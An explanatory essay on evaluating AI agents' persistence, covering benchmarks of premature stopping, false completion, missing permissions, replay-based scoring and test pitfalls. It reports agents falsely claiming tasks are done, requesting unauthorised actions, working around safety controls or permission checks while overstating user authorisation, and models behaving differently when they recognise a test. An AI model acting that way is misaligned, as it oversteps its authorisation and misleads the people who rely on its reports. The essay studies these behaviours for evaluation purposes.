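Agents may also correctly judge that a source is useless but keep querying it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents questions to answer from a source that kept failing. When researchers doubled the limit agents had been told about from 8 actions to 16, the agents typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often. Adding the agent's own count of useless results to its context at every step didn't make small models use that count to decide when to stop. One model stopped earlier when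 it was allowed to answer without evidence, but often before a source that would have recovered had returned anything. The larger budget and the general permission to stop changed when agents stopped, but didn't make that decision depend on the evidence.

### Stopping before a requested number

Agents also stop early when the user has specified exactly how much work to do. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, PushBench, in which agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items in a software project. A checker counted the different valid items they submitted. The paper distinguishes false completion, where the agent claims to be done before reaching the target, from premature stopping, where it ends the run or asks the user something without claiming to be done.

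The researchers compared three versions of the software around the agent. The standard version let the agent stop at any time. The second prevented it from stopping until the checker had confirmed the full count. The third also tracked submitted items, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to the next page. The table gives the share of 36 tasks completed with one of the two agent programs tested.

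| Model | Standard | Stop refused | Stop refused and progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |

Refusing to let agents stop helped much less than tracking their progress. An agent that can't remember what it has submitted will spend the extra time submitting it again. In a second set of tasks, where each item needed a small edit or answer, agents completed none of the tasks when the software only refused to let them stop, and 25% to 50% when it also tracked the backlog.

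The tracking software did some of the agent's work, so these results don't show the effect of persistence alone. The three models also performed almost equally well with it, which suggests that the software accounted for most of the difference. In a separate test, two commercial coding agents completed many of the tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

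### False finishes

On most tasks the agent has to judge whether it has finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, with 90 minutes for each task. Runs could earn partial credit between 0 and 1, and passed at 0.95. Of the 660 failed runs whose endings the paper classifies, 79% ran out of time, and the agent itself ended another 19% (124 runs).

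In 14 of those 124 runs, the agent had already scored at least 0.75, and the paper calls these false finishes. Half were on one task, a set of legal cases, where seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. That task may have had a requirement that was easy to miss. In the other 110 runs, the agent stopped with less than 0.75. Kimi K2.6 left most of the work undone when it stopped early, with an average score of 0.11.

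An agent's decision to stop is better evidence of success for some models than for others. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get published research software running, DeepSeek V4 Pro had succeeded in 20 of the 25 runs it ended itself, while GPT-5.4 Mini had succeeded in only 3 of 45 such runs.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, Li, Li and colleagues, extended the time limit to three hours. When an agent claimed to be done, the software checked the work and resumed the run if the work failed the check. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes. In runs where it never solved the task, it claimed to have finished 24 times on average.

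Across all models, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed. This figure exaggerates how often agents are wrong when they first stop, because a failed run can produce many false claims while a solved one needs only one true claim. If five runs pass on their first claim and five others make 24 false claims each, 96% of the claims come from failed runs, even though half of the first claims are right.

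Longer runs solved more tasks: 42% of the solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. But the third hour took 51% of the spending, because the agent resends its growing history at each step. A solution cost about \$90 in the first hour and \$708 in the third, before any discount for repeated text. The third hour was therefore worth paying for only if a solution was worth several hundred dollars.

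In 65 runs, the final score was clearly lower than an earlier one. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a later move can undo the agent's earlier progress.

### Missing permissions

Sometimes an agent can't finish because it lacks a permission that only a person can grant. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put this and other kinds of obstacles into otherwise solvable software repairs. They defined in advance what evidence would show an agent that it needed outside help. In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent gathered that evidence, on average within about eight steps. A third of the runs still continued until their 80 steps ran out. In a small share, the agent requested unauthorised actions, and every such request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help.

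The agents' estimates may have been part of the problem, since an agent can have the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. But when the researchers gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with unauthorised requests after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool gave agents an acceptable way to end without finishing, but no new information about the obstacle. In a few cases, agents asked for help when another attempt would have worked, and one model hardly ever used the tool.

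Developers report similar behaviour in current models. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety control or a faulty permission check, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised.

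OpenAI tested whether models stay within their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped those limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI says it improved alignment through both Astra's training data and the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning. The difference between the two models suggests that persistence doesn't inevitably lead to overstepping, though a score of zero on one test doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

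Working around a missing permission is a different fault from misjudging the chance of success. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of finishing if it gets past a restriction and no chance if it doesn't. It should still stop, because the restriction rules out that plan just as an order to stop would. Making the agent better at predicting success would only help it choose workarounds that succeed.

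Software that prevents an agent from stopping can make this fault worse. PushBench counts asking the user a question before reaching the target as premature stopping, and its controllers block it. This is reasonable when the agent has everything it needs, but an agent that lacks a permission needs to be able to ask for it. OpenAI describes Astra as waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions. On AutoLab, a few runs ended because the agent was waiting for approval from a user who wasn't there. Zheng and colleagues' restart rule would count that as quitting and start again, which would be a mistake if the approval was necessary.

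An agent that stops at an obstacle also has to report it, or the user may think the work is finished. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents asking for help almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their requests described only part of what they had already done and checked, so the person taking over would have to find out the rest.

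## How to test persistence in an agent evaluation

Records of long runs show when agents stopped, but seldom whether they were right to stop. To test that, an evaluator needs tasks where it is known whether the agent should persist or stop, and scores that distinguish agents that judge each case from those that persist or stop out of habit.

An agent's success rate and the length of its runs don't measure whether it persists with the right plans. For example, two agents might each attempt the same 200 tasks, all of which hit a setback, with 100 recoverable and 100 hopeless. The first agent ignores the evidence and quits 30% of each group at random, but finishes every recoverable task it continues. The second quits 10 recoverable tasks and 50 hopeless ones, but finishes only seven in nine of the recoverable tasks it continues. Both agents continue on 140 tasks and succeed on 70, even though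 only the second quits hopeless tasks more often than recoverable ones.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, object to judging agents by a single success rate because a low rate can come from bad plans, badly executed steps or poor use of feedback. When they scored these separately, execution was the main weakness, and making an agent more or less persistent would not fix that.

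Run length can also look far more informative than it is. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated alarms that warn when a simulated robot arm is failing. All 262 failures in its data ended at the time limit of 220 steps, so counting the steps in each finished episode separated failures from successes perfectly. That count is useless for deciding when to stop, because it identifies a failure only once the time has run out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one of the alarms scored 0.979 over whole episodes but 0.637 over their early parts.

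### Paired tasks

*AgentAbstain* uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of pairs right.

A test of persistence can use the same idea, but both versions must begin with the same bad results, and the evidence that distinguishes them must come later. For example, suppose an agent's task is to move a program from one database library to another, with the option of keeping the old one. In both versions, 40 of the program's 200 tests fail after the first stage, with identical error messages. At the next stage, the agent can read a more detailed log. In the recoverable version, the log shows that all 40 tests fail because of one conversion function that the agent hasn't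 written yet. In the hopeless version, it shows that they fail because the new library lacks a feature that the agent isn't allowed to add.

In a simulated business, the agent might open a shop in a new town, with the option to close it at any time. The shop loses the same amount in the recoverable and hopeless versions for eight weeks. In week nine, the agent can look up what share of first-time customers have returned. In the recoverable version, 60% have, enough for the shop to earn back its losses within the year. In the hopeless version, 5% have, and the shop will never cover its costs.

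The two versions are identical until the clue, so quitting before it shows only how readily the agent quits. Quitting that early can be a mistake even in the hopeless version. Suppose finishing a plan deducts 2 points, success adds 3, and half of such plans are recoverable. An agent that always finishes loses half a point on average. If only 0.3 of the 2 points are deducted by the time it reaches the clue, an agent that quits there only when the plan is hopeless gains 0.35 points on average. The evaluator should therefore score decisions before and after the clue separately.

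The evaluator should also record whether the agent saw evidence of a problem. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had shown the agent that evidence. Those agents already had the evidence and needed to respond to it better.

Impossible versions of a task are hard to write by hand. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made them automatically by removing the tools that every successful run had used. People who checked a sample agreed that about 94% of the new tasks were impossible. On the rest, an agent that correctly continued would be marked wrong.

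The nine models tested wrongly judged between 23.5% and 73.9% of the impossible tasks feasible. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but misjudged 54.6% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 51.1% of the original tasks and misjudged 23.5% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 may have better judgment, or it may just be more inclined to reject tasks in general. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations, because an agent can fail a solvable task without judging it impossible. The models also had to decide before starting work, so the test doesn't show how they respond to setbacks.

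### Setting up the runs

The evaluator should fix the budget and tell the agent the budget, the value of success, and the price of each turn. Without this information, the agent can't work out when to stop, and using the whole budget may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants.

The evaluator should then separately vary the noise, the delay and the resources already used. To vary the noise, the evaluator changes how often a sound plan fails its early checks and tells the agent the new rate. The more often sound plans fail these checks, the more failures the agent should accept before it quits. The agent's response should also depend on the kind of failure. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose putting different kinds of error into tool results to see whether the agent's response fits the error. For example, the agent should try again after mistyping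 a command, but make a new plan if it lacks a capability the current one needs. Their proposal is theoretical so far.

The evaluator can vary the delay by moving the first possible good result from, say, turn 10 to turn 30. An agent that knows about the change should tolerate negative feedback for longer, provided the plan is still worth the effort. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) builds families of tasks that need more and more steps, to find where agents start to fail. A test of persistence needs to keep the number of difficult steps constant, because otherwise the longer task would also test skill.

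Past spending should not affect the agent's decision, so the evaluator writes two versions of the task that differ only in how much the project has already spent, with the same remaining work and odds of success. In real projects, other factors rise along with spending. Barkett and colleagues list nearness to completion and personal responsibility for the first decision among the explanations for why people keep funding failing projects. Both versions should therefore have the same number of files left to convert, say ten, and name the same person as the author of the plan.

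At each turn, the software should record the evidence the agent has seen, the decision it makes and the reason it gives. The reason can reveal a misreading of the task, but it doesn't prove what caused the decision. Asking for a reason may also change the decision, so some runs should omit the question.

### Forcing the other choice

An agent can be right to quit a recoverable task if the task is beyond its own ability, so judging its decision depends on how well that same agent would have done by continuing. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an unfinished coding run as the probability that the same agent will succeed if it carries on. An evaluator can estimate this by saving the state of the run, restoring it to the moment when the agent quit, and making the agent continue.

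Suppose that continuing deducts 2 points, success earns 10 and quitting earns nothing. If the agent quit and six of ten forced continuations succeed, it lost an average of $0.6 \times 10 - 2 = 4$ points by quitting. If only one succeeds, quitting saved it an average of one point. Where the agent persisted, the evaluator restores the run to that decision and makes the agent switch to the alternative. If switching scores higher on average, the difference is how much the agent lost by persisting. Both comparisons count only what happens after the restored moment, so they exclude sunk costs.

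*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replay of this kind gives the correct difference on average, as long as the restored environment matches the original, including the parts the agent can't see. Zheng and colleagues' matched runs lacked this guarantee. In their replays, Lin and colleagues asked models for estimates but didn't change the models' actions.

The estimate for a single decision is rough. With ten continuations and an even chance of success, its standard error is about 1.6 points in this example. Averaging the estimates over 45 decisions to quit reduces it to about 0.24. To save effort, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues started with four continuations from each point and ran sixteen only where the answer was close.

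The evaluator also has to decide how long to keep refusing the agent's attempts to quit, since an agent that has tried once will often try again on the next turn. Forcing it to continue to the end of the budget makes persistence look worse than it is, because an agent free to choose could stop at the next piece of bad news. Forcing it to continue only until the next planned clue better matches the choice it really had. The restored run should also keep the original deadline. In one test with robots, resetting the time limit changed whether the run counted as recoverable in 29 of 55 failures.

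The result also depends on which actions the agent can take. Of 66 failed robot runs, only 14 had a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also make a scripted recovery movement, such as letting go and backing away. An evaluator who offers only "continue" and "quit" may therefore label a plan hopeless when a small repair would have saved it.

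Restoring a run is easier in some environments than in others. In the robot simulator, all 3,000 test replays reproduced the original movements exactly, but a further check found that some restored robots received different camera images, and the researchers had to rerun those cases. *RippleCP* (2026), which restores coding agents, saves the files and the conversation but not the running programs. The agent's output also varies between attempts, so repeating a comparison between two branches can reverse the result. The paper's remedy is to repeat such comparisons and keep the inconsistent ones.

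The evaluator should choose the restoration points by a rule fixed in advance, such as every decision to quit and the first decision after each clue. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train coding agents, warns that choosing the points after seeing the whole run gives some kinds of decision more weight than others. For example, choosing the most dramatic mistakes would make mistakes seem more harmful than they usually are.

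### Scoring judgment and readiness to quit

Two numbers from signal detection theory summarise the results. Quitting a hopeless task counts as a hit and quitting a recoverable one as a false alarm. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of each, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.85) \approx 1.04$. Discrimination, $d'$, measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of task apart, and is zero if it quits both equally often. The threshold, $c$, measures how much evidence it needs before it quits. A positive threshold means that it is reluctant to quit.

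Suppose agents A and B are each given 100 recoverable and 100 hopeless tasks. An agent loses 2 points for each task it continues and none for each task it quits, and it succeeds at every recoverable task it continues.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable tasks quit | 45 | 10 |
| Hopeless tasks quit | 85 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Threshold | −0.46 | 0.64 |
| Points if success is worth 10 | 410 | 620 |
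| Points if success is worth 3 | 25 | −10 |

Agent A continues on 55 recoverable tasks and 15 hopeless ones. If success is worth 10 points, it gains 8 on each recoverable task and loses 2 on each hopeless one, for a total of $55 \times 8 - 15 \times 2 = 410$. Agent B continues on 90 recoverable tasks and 50 hopeless ones, and scores $90 \times 8 - 50 \times 2 = 620$. If success is worth only 3 points, each recoverable task gains just 1, and A scores higher. The two agents score the same when success is worth 4.

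B's discrimination is slightly higher than A's, but the difference is less than half its standard error, and confirming it would take about 2,400 tasks of each kind. The difference in thresholds is more than seven times its standard error. The agents therefore appear to have similar judgment on this test, but they differ in how much negative feedback they need before they quit. When success is worth 10 points, an agent that never quit would earn 600, so B's judgment adds only 20, and A would score higher if it never quit.

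The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. If only 20% of tasks were hopeless, B would overtake A once success was worth more than 2.5. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model assesses damaged buildings, describes the same problem with accuracy. If a test contains many unsafe buildings, a model can score better by calling more buildings unsafe, without getting better at telling safe from unsafe. The mix matters in the replay results of *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) too, where keeping the current commitment beat replacing it in 90% of 384 short comparisons. A small predictor picked the better option about 96% of the time, but always persisting would have been right about 90% of the time.

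The robot study shows how much false alarms can matter. Stopping meant resetting the robot, which took as much time as ten typical successful runs. About 14% of runs failed, and each used as much time as 0.23 resets, so even an alarm that caught every failure at once would save an average of only 0.03 resets per run. A false alarm used the time of about 1.3 resets, including the new attempt. To save time overall, that alarm would have to interrupt fewer than about one in 36 successful runs. The alarm that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined most closely interrupted about one in 14.

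Real models also reach similar scores in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models with almost the same accuracy at deciding when to use a tool, though one rarely used it and the other used it most of the time. The researchers also shifted a model's threshold for using a tool, by adjusting its internal activity or by training it further, without significantly changing its ability to tell when a tool was needed. If the same holds for quitting, training an agent to be more patient may not change its ability to tell when it should quit.

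A poor detection rate doesn't always mean poor discrimination. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that planning agents recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable cases (8.9%), but wrongly gave up on only one of 1,440 solvable ones. These rates give a discrimination of about 1.85, higher than A's or B's, and a very high threshold of 2.27. The discrimination figure is fragile, because five false alarms instead of one would lower it to 1.35, and more than half the detections in one part of the study came from a single task.

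When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, zero quits in 100 tasks gives a rate of about 0.5%.

These scores need both kinds of task. The underthinking score, for example, is calculated only from wrong answers, so it can't show how often a model was right to abandon a line of thought.

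### Waiting for a promised reward

Two large experiments tested whether language models will wait for a larger reward. Both adapt the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child could eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of about 20 steps, the model chooses to wait or eat. Eating earns 1 point and ends the run, and waiting until the end earns 2.

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the test 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model waited to the end in 75.9% of runs and ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%. At any given step, the odds of eating were 66 times higher when the prompt had the model play a child rather than an adult. When the prompt gave neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

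*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials with eight models. The models ate early in 14,025 trials, or about 17%. Some models ate mostly at the start, some had a second risky period near the end, and others rarely ate at any point.

Both papers plot survival curves, which show the share of runs still waiting at each step. If 100 agents start and 10 quit at the first step, the curve falls to 90%. If a server fault then cuts off 30 of the remaining 90 agents, and 6 of the other 60 quit at the second step, the chance of getting past that step is 90%, so the curve falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. Counting the 30 interrupted agents as quitting would have given 54%. The method assumes that the interrupted agents were no more likely to quit than the others. That is reasonable for a server fault, but not for a budget limit that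 cuts off the agents in most trouble first.

A survival curve is also safer to report than a single typical time. For example, Manakina and colleagues report a median time to eating of 14.8 steps. This can't be the median for all runs, because in three quarters of them the agent never ate. It also can't be the median for the runs in which the agent ate, because in just over half of those it ate at the first opportunity. The figure may be an average of medians from separate conditions.

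Neither experiment tests whether an agent can judge a doubtful plan. The larger reward is certain, waiting carries no penalty, and the agent receives no new evidence along the way, so an agent that never quits anything gets a perfect score. With no hopeless cases, the evaluator can't calculate discrimination. If the agent had reason to doubt the promise, it should wait only if it thought the chance of getting the second marshmallow was above one half, since eating is worth 1 point and waiting is worth 2 points times that chance. An evaluator could make a small paired test by sometimes breaking the promise, after giving the agent a clue that this would happen.

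In a paired test, the evaluator can plot one survival curve for the recoverable tasks and another for the hopeless ones. Apart from random variation, the curves should match until the clue arrives, then separate if the agent has any judgment. They also show how long the agent takes to act on the clue, which a count of quits would not.

The experiments are more useful as a warning that a model's stated reasons for quitting may not be the real ones. In Bogdanov and colleagues' larger study, 19.7% of the explanations for quitting late cited tiredness or boredom. The researchers doubt that the models were depleting any resource, and suggest that they had learned how people talk about waiting.

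### What can distort the results

Small changes to the prompt can move an agent's decision threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. This moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the stated share. The models' ability to tell AI texts from others changed little, and in no consistent direction. An evaluator should therefore give every agent the same statement, if any, about how many tasks are hopeless. Even then, a threshold measured with one prompt may not hold for the same model with another.

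The wording of a question can also affect an agent's answer. Dong and colleagues repeated their questions in reversed wording, so that "No" meant acting. Four of the 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "No", while the other 12 were reluctant either way. A persistence test can check for this bias by asking some agents whether to continue and others whether to stop. Prompts that demand more reflection can change answers too. In both marshmallow experiments, models that had to question themselves before answering were slightly more likely to eat early.

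The software around the model can affect persistence more than the prompt does. When Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planning agent and an executing agent, the average share of impossible tasks that agents wrongly continued fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same software, including the same way to stop or ask for help.

Agents also differ in ability, so *AgentAbstain* adds a second score that counts only the pairs where the agent completed the task it should have done. On those pairs, the median model still failed to hold back 41% of the time. However, this scores each model on its own set of pairs, and a weak model's set may be easier. Forced continuation accounts for ability more directly because it compares each decision with what the same agent could have achieved.

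Low discrimination can also mean that the clue was too weak. Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge which of two unfinished coding runs was more promising. In their training experiments, its judgments matched the final results only about 60% to 65% of the time. Before blaming the agent for low discrimination, an evaluator should check that a person or a simple program can use the clue to tell the two versions apart.

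A model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the test requires. In Bose's conformity experiment, a Llama model with an agreeable character followed the group's wrong answer 46.2% of the time in the textbook version, but only 3.8% of the time when the scenario was new. An evaluation of persistence should therefore use unfamiliar tasks and avoid words such as "sunk cost". The hopeless tasks should also look like ordinary work, since a model that has learned to expect a trick may quit at the first odd detail.

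Forced continuations raise a further problem because the agent would not have produced them by itself. The easiest way to force one is to insert a sentence in the agent's voice saying that it has decided to carry on. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes recognise text that someone else has inserted into their side of a conversation, and sometimes return to their usual behaviour without mentioning it. This also happened with records of coding work, although the models were partly noticing accidental formatting. It is safer for the software to openly refuse the agent's request to stop, using the same words each time.

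An agent forced to continue a plan it tried to drop may put little effort into it, which would make the plan look worse than it was. The evaluator can partly check for this because the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the evaluator restores the same moment twenty times and lets the agent choose freely, and the agent quits twelve times and carries on eight times. The evaluator can then compare those eight runs with runs from the same point in which the agent was forced to continue. If the forced runs do clearly worse, they probably underestimate the plan's value, though the difference could also arise because the agent carried on in the eight runs after thinking of something better to try.
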